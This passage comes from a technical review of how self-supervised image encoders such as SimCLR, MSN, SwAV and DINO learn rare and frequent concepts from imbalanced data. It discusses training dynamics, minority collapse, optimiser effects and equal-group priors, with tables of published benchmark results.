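The delay also requires images of one concept to resemble each other. In the small model, all 134,000 images of the top concept push in exactly the same direction, so their effects add up. Kunstner and colleagues found that when all samples are nearly at right angles to each other, gradient descent fits all classes quickly despite a heavy imbalance, because each sample has its own direction and its class size no longer matters. Photographs of baseball lie somewhere between these extremes.

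Trained networks show the stepwise growth that the equations predict. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) tracked the embeddings of ResNets during training with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg. The eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the embeddings use each direction, rose in steps, so at a given moment some directions had grown and the rest had hardly started. These measurements show the order in which directions grow, but they don't link a direction to a particular concept or its frequency.

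### Neurons that specialise and neurons that mix

In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out the training dynamics of a nonlinear network with one attention head followed by a single layer of neurons. Each input has several tokens, each the sum of a few features plus random noise that may be stronger than the features. The features are at right angles to each other, and each occurs with its own frequency. Matching pairs contain the same features, and non-matching samples are independent.

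Training goes through three stages. In the first, each neuron's weights grow along the features and shrink in all other directions. As in the linear model, they grow faster along more frequent features. In the second, some neurons, which Liao and colleagues call "lucky", specialise in a single feature, while others respond to a mixture. In the last, the weights settle. The bounds on a neuron's final weight for a feature are proportional to that feature's frequency relative to the most frequent one, so rare features again end up weaker.

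They also prove a minimum number of specialised neurons per feature. With d features and m neurons, that minimum is proportional to

m · d^(−(ε_max/ε_min)²),

where ε_max and ε_min are the highest and lowest feature frequencies. If all features are equally common, this gives about m/d neurons each. Imbalance also raises the upper limit on how many features a single neuron can mix. Liao and colleagues argue that mixed neurons help only some later tasks and that a larger network is therefore necessary to capture every feature cleanly.

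The formula gives only a guaranteed minimum, though, and that minimum shrinks very quickly. With 1,000 features and a frequency ratio of only 2, it is proportional to m/10¹², which guarantees nothing for any realistic network, and web data has ratios in the thousands. The theory's result that rare features grow more slowly is solid, but we can't use the bound to predict how many neurons a rare concept gets in practice.

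The remedy they analyse is temporary pruning, which others had already tried. In each round, the program switches off the fraction of neurons with the smallest weights, computes the loss without them, and then updates the full network. Neurons for rare features have small weights, so pruning removes them first. This raises the loss on images with rare features, which gives those images more influence on the next update. The theory predicts that the final weight on a rare feature no longer depends on the frequency ratio, assuming that pruning removes only neurons for the rarest feature and that all other features have comparable weights.

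They tested this with linear probes on long-tailed versions of three image datasets. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the most frequent 20% of classes and the rarest 20%.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
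| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Pruning helped much more on the skewed datasets than on balanced CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it also narrowed the accuracy gap between frequent and rare classes, as the theory predicts. On skewed CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 7 points but the gap hardly changed, so frequent and rare classes must have improved by similar amounts. Extra attention to rare features is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason pruning works.

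The gaps without pruning are also smaller than expected from the linear model. Even with 100 times fewer images, the rarest CIFAR-10 classes were less than 6 points behind the most frequent ones.

### When rare classes merge

In an extreme case, called minority collapse, the embeddings of different rare classes become identical, so no classifier can separate them. Researchers first studied this in networks trained on labels. For contrastive learning, earlier work had proved it only in the limit where the rare classes' shares of the data approach zero. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, derived a threshold above zero below which collapse already occurs.

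Their result concerns the lowest possible loss, rather than the path of training. It makes these assumptions:

- Every sample belongs to exactly one class, and matching pairs always come from the same class.
- Non-matching samples are independent draws from the whole dataset, so some of them share the anchor's class.
- Embeddings have a length of at most 1.
- The network is flexible enough to give any input any embedding.
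- The embedding has at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes.

Under these conditions, all samples of a class have the same embedding at the optimum. If the classes are balanced, the class embeddings are as far apart as possible, at equal angles. Imbalance changes these angles. They generally have no simple formula, but a standard optimisation program can compute them.

The collapse result assumes one majority class and at least two minority classes of equal size. With InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss that SimCLR uses, all minority classes merge into a single point opposite the majority class if the majority's share is at least 0.9292. This holds for any number of minority classes and non-matching samples.

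The loss weights each pair of classes by how often it occurs. Most of a rare class's non-matching pairs are with the majority class, so the loss falls most if the rare class's embedding moves as far as possible from the majority's. Every rare class is therefore pushed toward the same point, the one opposite the majority's embedding. Rare classes also repel each other, but they are paired too seldom for this to have much effect.

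The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional embedding on 2,700 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 150 of each of two others. The majority share was 0.9, just below the threshold, but the two small classes still merged almost perfectly. With half the images in one class and a quarter in each of the others, the two smaller classes ended up about 93 degrees apart, compared with 120 degrees for balanced classes. Both results closely matched the computed optimum. Because the tests used labels to choose the matching pairs, they check the theory rather than ordinary self-supervised training.

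Web data is far from this setting, since no single concept makes up 90% of a crawl. In Vo and colleagues' clustering, websites make up about 3% of a large pool of web images, and even in the 1,000-concept example with α = 2, the top concept makes up only 61%. Web images also show several concepts at once, and there are probably many more concepts than dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues list as open problems the case with too few dimensions and the thresholds for more than one majority class.

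The loss in their theorem also has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1, whereas contrastive models often use 0.1 or less. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions add a term to the loss proportional to e^(−2/τ), which is 0.14 at τ = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at τ = 0.1. At a low temperature, the majority class therefore barely repels a class that is already far away, while two merged rare classes still repel each other at full strength. Adding a temperature to the same formula, for three classes and very many non-matching samples, gives a threshold of about 0.90 at τ = 1, which agrees with the experiment. At τ = 0.1, the rare classes merge completely only if each has a share below about one in a billion.

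The optimum also depends on the form of the embedding. If the embedding's components cannot be negative and it has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, the optimum places all classes at right angles, however unequal their sizes. So complete collapse is a poor description of what happens to rare concepts in web-trained models. Partial crowding, as in the test with the 93-degree angle, seems more plausible, although a low temperature should reduce that too. Some training methods also favor groups of equal size, which changes the optimum.

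### What the optimiser changes

The small linear model was trained with plain gradient descent, which few developers now use for large models. Most use Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. A weight with small gradients therefore moves almost as fast as one with large gradients. Radford and colleagues, for example, trained CLIP with a version of Adam.

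Kunstner and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer greatly affects how well a model learns rare words. They trained the small version of GPT-2, a language model, on Wikipedia text and grouped the words to predict by frequency, with each group covering about 10% of the text. The loss on the rarest groups hardly fell with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while Adam reduced the loss on every group.

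Language might differ from images in many ways, so they also built skewed image data. They copied images of handwritten digits and added a barcode in the corner of each copy to create about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They combined these with the 10 original classes, which had about 5,000 images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam fitted both halves. They also took two subsets of ImageNet of similar size, one with equal classes and one where the kth largest class had a share proportional to 1/k. SGD and Adam performed about equally well on the balanced subset, but Adam was clearly better on the skewed one. This comparison is convincing because both subsets came from the same collection and differed mainly in their class sizes.

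The gap between SGD and Adam also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of batches isn't the cause. Scaling all steps to the same overall size helped only a little. The direction of the step mattered most. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, did about as well as Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns rarer classes more slowly when each class has a single input at right angles to the others. The loss of class k falls in proportion to 1/(p_k·t), where p_k is the class's share of the data and t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on p_k. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because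 each input lines up with a single coordinate.

Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids this dependence on coordinates. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and splits it into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. It then makes all the strengths equal before taking the step. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes the effect as preventing a few strong directions from dominating the update.

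*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) works out how a linear classifier learns under spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of Muon. The data are noisy classes with centres at right angles. Gradient descent learns the direction of a frequent class faster than that of a rare one. Spectral gradient descent learns all the class directions at the same speed until each reaches its final value. In the paper's example, with class shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final values are about 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, so the rarest class finishes first.

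Both methods end at the same solution, so spectral descent has an advantage only if training stops early. The same holds for the small linear model. With 1,000 dimensions and an orthogonal initialisation, spectral descent would bring the concept of rank 100 to half its final strength about ten times sooner than the top concept. But rare concepts would get no more room, because the final strengths would still equal the shares and the best 100-dimensional embedding would still leave out 900 concepts.

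Vasudeva and colleagues used Muon and two simpler optimisers to train ResNets on versions of the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which large classes had 20 times as many images as small ones. All three optimisers gave about the same accuracy on the large classes, but Muon gave higher accuracy on the small ones, especially early in training.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the features themselves, using images with a handwritten digit on top and a car or truck below. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. After training, they froze the features and refitted only the final layer on balanced data. Features from Adam and Muon did much better than those from SGD, so SGD had learned less about the vehicles, not just weighted them badly in the last layer.

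Muon's lead over Adam was less consistent. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than Adam. On a task that involves classifying how two sentences relate, Adam did better on the worst-performing group, and on photographs of celebrities the two did about equally well.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found a clearer difference when they trained a 160-million-parameter language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. The number of times each person appeared followed a power law. They then tested the model on birthdays, employers and similar facts. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the frequent people. On the rare ones, accuracy was poor with SGD, better with Adam, and substantially better still with Muon.

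They also found that using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that write information into the model's internal state gave most of the benefit, while using it only for the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to gave little. Earlier research had found that the first group stores facts, so the result fits the idea that Muon gives each stored fact a more equal share of the update. Muon's weights in that group were also spread more evenly over directions than Adam's.

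Their theory may explain why Adam's results vary. It covers a one-layer memory whose facts are represented by vectors at right angles to one another. When a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the data, one large step of gradient descent can leave the model nearly certain of the best-learned fact but close to guessing at random on the worst-learned. After one step of Muon, all the facts are learned almost equally well. Adam, simplified to sign descent, matches Muon if the vectors for different facts use separate coordinates, but can leave some facts much better learned than others if the vectors share coordinates.

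These optimiser experiments all used labels or next-word prediction, so they don't show how much of the delay remains in an image encoder that learns without labels. They do suggest that the linear model's 61-fold and 414-fold delays are too long for networks trained with Adam or Muon. Even with plain gradient descent, the gap between the best- and worst-learned facts in Wang and colleagues' one-layer experiments first grew and then shrank as the loss fell, because the model had little left to learn about the frequent facts.

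## How training objectives that favour equal-sized groups handle unequal data

Many image encoders learn by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies, or views, of the same photograph. A network can do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same embedding, which encodes nothing. These methods, called joint-embedding methods, must therefore keep the embeddings from collapsing to one point. SimCLR pushes apart the embeddings of views from different photographs. Other methods penalise correlations between the components of the embedding, or spread the images over many groups.

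Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that these safeguards have the side effect of favouring features that sort images into groups of about equal size. ImageNet's object classes are about equal in size, but those in web data aren't, so training on web data may miss the features that identify a concept and instead learn others, such as pose or texture, that split the images more evenly.

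### Entropy terms and equal shares

The preference is easiest to see in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a method that uses K prototypes. A prototype is a vector that serves as the centre of a group, and training adjusts the prototypes together with the encoder. The network compares each view with every prototype and converts the similarities into probabilities. Write p and p⁺ for the probabilities of an image's two views, and p̄ for the average of p over a batch of N images. The loss is

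(1/N) Σ H(p⁺, p) − λH(p̄).

The cross-entropy H(p⁺, p) is lowest when the network assigns both views to the same prototype with full confidence. The entropy H(p̄) is highest, at ln K, when the batch spreads evenly over all K prototypes, and λ sets the weight of this entropy in the loss. Without the entropy term, the network could assign every image to one prototype and reach a loss of zero.

Suppose there are two prototypes, 90% of the images in a batch show baseball and 10% show guenons, and half the images of each subject have grass in the background. If the network sorts the images confidently, the cross-entropy is zero whether it sorts by subject or by grass. The entropy of the average is 0.33 when it sorts by subject and 0.69 when it sorts by grass. Sorting by grass therefore gives the lower loss, so the loss does not reward the network for encoding the subject.

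With more prototypes the network can encode more than one distinction, but the objective still favours equal-sized groups. In the 1,000-concept example, one prototype per concept would give an entropy of about 5.2, compared with a maximum of 6.9 for 1,000 prototypes. Entropy reaches that maximum when each prototype has 1,000 images. The most common concept would then fill about 134 prototypes, while the 867 concepts with fewer than 1,000 images each would share about 270.

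SwAV, another method with prototypes, uses a constraint instead of a penalty. Before each update, it adjusts the assignments so that every prototype receives an equal share of the batch. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm does this by alternately rescaling the totals per prototype and the totals per image until both fit. In a batch of 90 baseball images and 10 guenons with two prototypes, each prototype receives 50 images, so 40 baseball images are grouped with the guenons. The network then learns to predict the adjusted assignment of one view of an image from another view.

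### The link to k-means

K-means is a clustering algorithm that splits large concepts and merges small ones. Assran and colleagues prove that SwAV amounts to k-means with fixed group sizes, and that MSN amounts to a softer version that penalises unequal groups.

Assran and colleagues extend the argument to VICReg, which has no prototypes. VICReg pulls the two views together, keeps the variance of each embedding component from falling too low, and pushes the covariances between components towards zero. They merge the variance and covariance terms into one penalty on the distance between the covariance matrix and the identity matrix. If the pull between views is much stronger than this penalty, the loss becomes the k-means loss plus a term that keeps the group centres at right angles. Earlier work showed that the VICReg and SimCLR losses are equivalent under certain conditions, so the result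 also applies to SimCLR under those conditions.

The link to equal-sized groups is looser for VICReg than for MSN and SwAV. Each group in the proof consists of the altered copies of one image, so the groups are equal in size however unequal the classes are. If the simplified VICReg loss were computed over the whole dataset, a rare feature could also score as well as a common one, as under the spectral loss of HaoChen and colleagues, as long as the embedding had a larger value wherever the rare feature occurs.

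The preference for even splits comes back when the program computes the loss on batches. A feature that occurs in a share q of the images appears about Nq times in a batch of N images. If the feature is rare, its measured variance is zero in some batches and far above the target in others. Even with the best choice of scale, encoding the feature removes only about Nq/(1 + Nq) of the penalty on its component. For a batch of 1,024, that is 58% for the 100th most common concept and 12% for the rarest, but nearly 100% for a feature that half the images share.

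### Changing the batches but not the images

To test whether batch composition matters, Assran and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet without labels, using five methods and two ways of drawing batches. Balanced batches contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes, picked at random. The other batches contained only 8 classes for SimCLR and 2 for MSN and VICReg. Each image had the same chance of selection either way, so the training data as a whole stayed the same. The table gives the change in score, in points, when batches contained few classes, compared with balanced batches.

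| Method | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | CIFAR-100 | Distance in rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

The caption in the paper gives the subtraction the wrong way round, but the text makes clear that the negative numbers are losses.

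MAE, the masked autoencoder, reconstructs each image separately. Data2vec, a joint-embedding method, avoids collapse through its architecture and settings, without a term computed over the batch. The damage therefore seems to come from the batch-wide term rather than from matching views. Pictures generated from MSN's prototypes fit this explanation. With balanced batches, the prototypes often corresponded to ImageNet classes, and with two-class batches they corresponded to shapes, poses and textures.

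The test is far more extreme than web data. In the 1,000-concept example, a random batch of 4,096 images would contain about 700 different concepts. Each batch in the test had only a few classes, with equal numbers of images, so the experiment tests a shortage of classes rather than unequal class sizes. SimCLR's result may also have another cause, because with 8 classes about one in eight non-matching pairs shows the same class, and training pushes those images apart. The experiment shows that batch composition can matter a great deal, but we can't use it to estimate the loss from ordinary web batches.

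### A power-law target

In a smaller experiment, Assran and colleagues tested unequal sizes directly by pasting a handwritten digit into the corner of grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The ten photo classes were equally common, but the digits followed a power law with α = 0.5, so the most common digit appeared on about 20% of the images and the rarest on about 6%. After pretraining with a target of equal-sized groups, an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding showed different digits, so the model had discarded the digit. After pretraining with a target that matched the digits' distribution, the neighbours all showed the same digit. The evidence consists of example pictures rather than accuracy figures, but the effect appeared even with this mild skew.

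Prior Matching for Siamese Networks (PMSN) changes one term of MSN's loss. MSN maximises the entropy of p̄, which is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of p̄ from the uniform distribution. PMSN replaces the uniform distribution with any distribution the developer chooses.

Assran and colleagues tested unequal target group sizes on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed set of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species. One target used the true share of each species, which a developer with unlabelled data wouldn't know. The other was a generic power law with exponent 0.25. They also tried the power law on ImageNet with a larger network.

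| Pretraining data | Target | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | Places205 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | Equal groups | 29.1% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | True species shares | 32.1% | 60.3% | 38.3% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Power law | 30.1% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | Equal groups | 41.9% | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet | Power law | 22.0% | 63.8% | 38.3% |

The power law gained at most a point on these tests when the data was skewed, but lost 19.9 points on iNaturalist when the data was balanced. A wrong guess therefore hurts far more than a roughly right one helps. For a web crawl, the developer would have to guess both the number of concepts and their distribution. Assran and colleagues describe the results as a demonstration and don't claim to have solved the problem.

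A later test casts doubt on even this small gain. In *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) pretrained both methods on iNaturalist 2018, trying three penalty strengths for each. With a linear probe, the best MSN run reached 43.8% and the best PMSN run 41.8%. MSN also led on the rarest species, by 41.8% to 39.7%. Its lead shrank as the penalty grew, and at the strongest setting the two methods were nearly equal, at 40.9% and 41.0%. After fine-tuning, PMSN was slightly ahead, at 64.2% against 63.5%. MSN's probe score was almost 15 points higher than in the original experiment, so training and testing details seem to matter more than the shape of the target.

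### Duplicate prototypes

Govindarajan and colleagues also found that networks can meet the equal-sized target without forming equal-sized groups. DINO, a widely used method with prototypes, starts with 65,536 of them, but one DINO model trained on ImageNet had only 1,078 distinct ones, counting prototypes less than about 13 degrees apart as the same. Large groups of images tended to have many copies of their prototype. If 20 copies each receive an equal share of the images, their group is 20 times as large as one with a single prototype, but the loss counts each copy separately, so the distribution still meets the target.

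Duplicate prototypes weaken the argument that such losses force concepts into equal groups, but they also leave fewer distinct groups than the developer intended. On iNaturalist, an encoder trained with iBOT, a method related to DINO, ended up with 1,804 distinct prototypes for 8,142 species, so many species had to share a prototype.

Govindarajan and colleagues added a loss term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour. The number of distinct prototypes rose to 7,895, and linear-probe accuracy on iNaturalist rose from 50.1% to 51.1%. On ImageNet, accuracy for the same type of network stayed at 77.9%. Duplicate prototypes let a model avoid forming equal-sized groups, so if equal-sized groups were the main problem on skewed data, reducing the duplicates should have lowered accuracy. The benefit of finer groups may outweigh the harm from the uniform target.

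*Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the duplicates to training the encoder and prototypes together. To avoid them, the researchers update the prototypes separately, as the centres of a statistical mixture model fitted to the embeddings. They tested this method and the spreading term on iNaturalist 2018 with DINO and CARP, which compares each image with random blocks of prototypes. The table splits the species into head (more than 100 training images), medium and tail (at most 20).

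| Method | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55.2% | 46.2% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| DINO with spreading term | 59.8% | 50.4% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| DINO with separate prototypes | 44.9% | 37.3% | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| CARP | 56.0% | 46.9% | 42.5% | 45.9% |
| CARP with spreading term | 55.5% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| CARP with separate prototypes | 59.1% | 49.3% | 45.9% | 48.9% |

More distinct prototypes helped in two cases and hurt in two. Arteaga and colleagues suspect that settings tuned for one method or dataset don't carry over to another. Where the remedies worked, they improved the encoders but hardly reduced their bias, because they helped rare and frequent species about equally. The gap between head and tail went from 13.3 to 14.8 points for DINO and from 13.5 to 13.2 for CARP.

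### Uninformative negatives

An earlier explanation concerns the non-matching images, or negatives. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) pretrained ResNet-50 networks on large, less curated image sets with MoCLR, a refined SimCLR, and with BYOL. BYOL has no negatives and trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. Both methods scored 74.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe after pretraining on ImageNet. After pretraining on 95 million Flickr images, MoCLR scored 65.1% and BYOL scored 65.3%.

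Tian and colleagues suggest that negatives drawn from such varied data are too easy, because a network can tell a spaniel from a beach or a face without learning anything specific to spaniels. To test this, they pretrained only on ImageNet's 130 classes of dogs, wolves and foxes and measured accuracy on those classes. SimCLR reached 74.1%, compared with 69.4% after pretraining on all of ImageNet with five times as many updates. In the same comparison, MoCLR rose from 75.3% to 77.5% and BYOL from 76.5% to 77.3%.

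Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train a base model on all the data and cluster its embeddings into 5 or 10 groups.
2. Train a separate expert model on each group.
3. Train a final model to predict the embeddings of both the base model and the relevant expert.

With Flickr data, the final model reached 68.5% on ImageNet, compared with 66.1% for MoCLR and 67.0% for BYOL after slightly more training. Clustering improved accuracy in a version of the experiment on ImageNet itself, where the method scored 75.8%, compared with 73.1% when the groups were random and 74.3% when every expert trained on the full dataset. The best Flickr-trained model was still almost 6 points behind plain pretraining on ImageNet.

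### Whether the explanations conflict

Tian and colleagues found that training on a narrower set of images helps, while Assran and colleagues found that narrow batches do great damage. The experiments differ in how narrow the batches were. The dog subset still has 130 classes of roughly equal size, so sorting by breed gives an even split. Dogs and their relatives make up 13% of ImageNet's classes, so under an equal-groups objective they get about 13% of the groups when the network trains on all of ImageNet, and all of the groups when it trains only on them. The equal-groups account therefore also predicts that training on the subset gives better features for dogs. A batch with only two classes can fill many groups only if the network splits images of the same class, for example by pose or texture.

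The two accounts are mostly compatible. Both imply that the network learns whatever features best separate the images in a batch, but one remedy changes which images appear together and the other changes the target.

BYOL has no negatives and no explicit term that spreads embeddings over the batch, yet it lost 9.0 points with Flickr data, about as much as MoCLR's 9.2. Much of the drop must therefore have another cause. The most obvious is that pretraining on ImageNet gives an advantage in a test on ImageNet.

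### Other changes to the objective

Some remedies change how strongly the loss separates images. In a contrastive loss, a low temperature puts most of the weight on the nearest negatives, so the network learns details that distinguish single images. A high temperature spreads the weight over many negatives, so it learns broad groups. Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues argue in *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (2023) that frequent classes benefit from grouping, but a rare class has so few images that grouping is likely to merge them with images of other classes.

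The researchers first used class labels to compare temperatures on a long-tailed CIFAR-10. A temperature of τ = 1 worked better for a frequent class and τ = 0.1 for a rare one, and giving each half of the classes its own temperature improved the overall result. Since real pretraining has no labels, they then moved τ back and forth between 0.1 and 1 during training for all images. With a linear probe trained on a small balanced set, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.9% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 42.6% to 45.2% on a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes. Temporary pruning reached 71.0% and 42.7%, respectively.

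Even varying the temperature randomly works better than keeping it fixed, so variation itself seems to help. But the effect isn't universal. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 150, the temperature schedule raised MoCo, another contrastive method, only from 22.7% to 22.8%.

Another approach gives rare images more weight. Lin, Chen and Wang, in *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Long-Tailed Learning*, train 128 prototypes with no equal-size constraint, so most of them represent frequent classes. An image that resembles few prototypes probably belongs to a rare class, so it gets more weight in the next training stage. On a long-tailed version of the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the rarest third of classes was 43.2%, compared with 34.9% for BYOL, which weights all images equally. But Lin and colleagues start from a network already trained with the pruning method, which alone comes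 within about a point of their result on rare classes. That smaller difference is probably the better estimate of what the weighting adds.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, make a simpler change to DINO by using only a random subset of the prototypes at each training step. An image of a rare concept is then often not compared with the prototypes of the most frequent concepts. This improved transfer to other tasks after pretraining on uncurated web images. Arteaga and colleagues note that CARP's random blocks work in much the same way, which may explain why 10.8% of its prototypes stay distinct, compared with 1.5% of DINO's.

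### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The training of large recent encoders still favours even groups. According to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2 replaced DINO's running-average method of balancing assignments with SwAV's Sinkhorn-Knopp step, and added a term that spreads the embeddings of each batch evenly over a sphere. Even so, when Arteaga and colleagues reproduced DINOv2, they found that only about 2% of the prototypes for whole images were distinct, compared with 84% of those for image patches.

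For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues ran the same training on raw web images and on images rebalanced with clustering. The model trained on raw images did about as well on ImageNet, scoring 84.8% against 85.4% with a linear probe and 80.1% against 79.4% with nearest-neighbour classification. It did much worse at identifying species in iNaturalist 2021 (70.1% against 81.3%) and at finding pictures of the same Paris landmark (63.3 against 85.2). We would expect large losses on fine distinctions and small ones on everyday objects if common web content takes up most of the groups. But the two datasets also contain different images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

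## Why self-supervised models lose less from imbalance than supervised ones

To isolate the effect of imbalance, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, drew balanced and imbalanced subsets of the same size from one labelled dataset. They trained the same network on each subset, with and without labels. Imbalance harmed the self-supervised features only slightly, and less than it harmed the supervised ones.

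### Balanced and skewed sets of equal size

Liu and colleagues' main skewed dataset is ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 115,846 images, in which the largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5. They describe the skew by r, the ratio of the smallest class's size to the largest's, which is about 0.004 here. The balanced counterpart has the same number of images, or about 116 per class. They also made smaller versions of both sets and a more skewed set with r = 0.0025, in which the smallest class has 3 images.

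For self-supervised training they used MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and SimSiam, which learns similar features for two views of an image without using non-matching images. They tested the features on the same domain by training a linear probe on the full, balanced ImageNet. They tested transfer by fine-tuning the network on four small datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and pets, and averaging the accuracies.

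Write A(n, r) for the accuracy after pretraining on n images with ratio r. The relative gap is

Δ(n, r) = [A(n, 1) − A(n, r)] / A(n, 1),

the fraction of the balanced model's accuracy that imbalance removes. The table gives same-domain results for r = 0.004, with gaps calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, skewed | Relative gap | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, skewed | Relative gap |
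|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% | 49.5% | 1.8% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 2.6% |
| 87,000 | 43.5% | 43.2% | 0.7% | 51.6% | 49.6% | 3.9% |
| 58,000 | 40.9% | 39.5% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| 29,000 | 37.0% | 36.6% | 1.1% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 7.9% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% | 30.5% | 1.0% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The gap averaged 1.6% for MoCo v2 and 4.8% for supervised training. On transfer, MoCo v2's gaps were within about half a percent of zero, and the skewed set gave slightly better features at three of the five dataset sizes. The supervised gaps on transfer ranged from 1.4% to 2.4%.

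The steeper set has no balanced counterpart of equal size, but its 60,000-image version is close in size to the balanced set of 58,000. Training on the steeper set instead of the balanced one lowered MoCo v2's performance by 5.1% on ImageNet and 1.1% on transfer, while supervised training lost 8.9% and 3.9%. SimSiam scored 81.4% on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, compared with 82.0% on balanced data.

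These differences are small, and the ImageNet runs don't show how much accuracy varies from one pretraining run to the next, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. The ordering is more convincing, because self-supervised training had the smaller gap at every size and in both tests. In the table, halving the balanced set from 116,000 to 58,000 images lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by 9.5 points, about ten times the drop caused by imbalance at the larger size.

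A model can lose less to imbalance without doing better on rare classes. In the table, supervised features are more accurate than self-supervised ones at every size except the smallest, even after pretraining on imbalanced data. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Delving Deep into Simplicity Bias for Long-Tailed Image Recognition*, found a much larger difference on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 when they froze the pretrained features and trained the classifier on balanced samples.

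| Pretraining | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.8% | 56.9% | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| MoCo v2 only | 31.2% | 30.4% | 24.4% | 28.9% |
| Labels and MoCo v2 | 64.3% | 56.4% | 48.2% | 56.7% |

MoCo v2 had the smaller difference between frequent and rare classes, 7 points compared with 17, but it was far worse on both. Combining the two helped the rare classes most.

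Liu and colleagues also tried self-supervised pretraining with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-LT, then fine-tuned on its skewed labels and retrained the classifier, sampling classes equally. This reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for the same classifier retraining without self-supervised pretraining and 54.9% for RIDE, a method designed for long-tailed recognition.

### A three-class example

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the features a network learns from the frequent classes under each kind of training. Supervised training favors features that separate the labeled classes. Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the network also learns features that capture other variation among images of the frequent classes, and some of these may help with rare classes.

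Their example has two frequent classes, one rare class and d-dimensional inputs. Let e₁ and e₂ be two directions at right angles, ξ random noise in all d dimensions, and q either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inputs are

- class 1 (frequent): x = e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- class 2 (frequent): x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- class 3 (rare): x = e₂ + ρξ

Only e₁ separates the two frequent classes. Both also vary strongly along e₂, but in the same way, so e₂ doesn't help tell them apart, though it is needed to identify the rare class.

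The theorem sets τ = d^(1/5) and ρ = d^(−1/5) and allows at most d^(1/5) rare examples. With d = 100,000, τ is 10, ρ is 0.1, and there are at most ten rare examples. The noise is weak in any single direction, but across all 100,000 directions the noise vector has a length of about 32.

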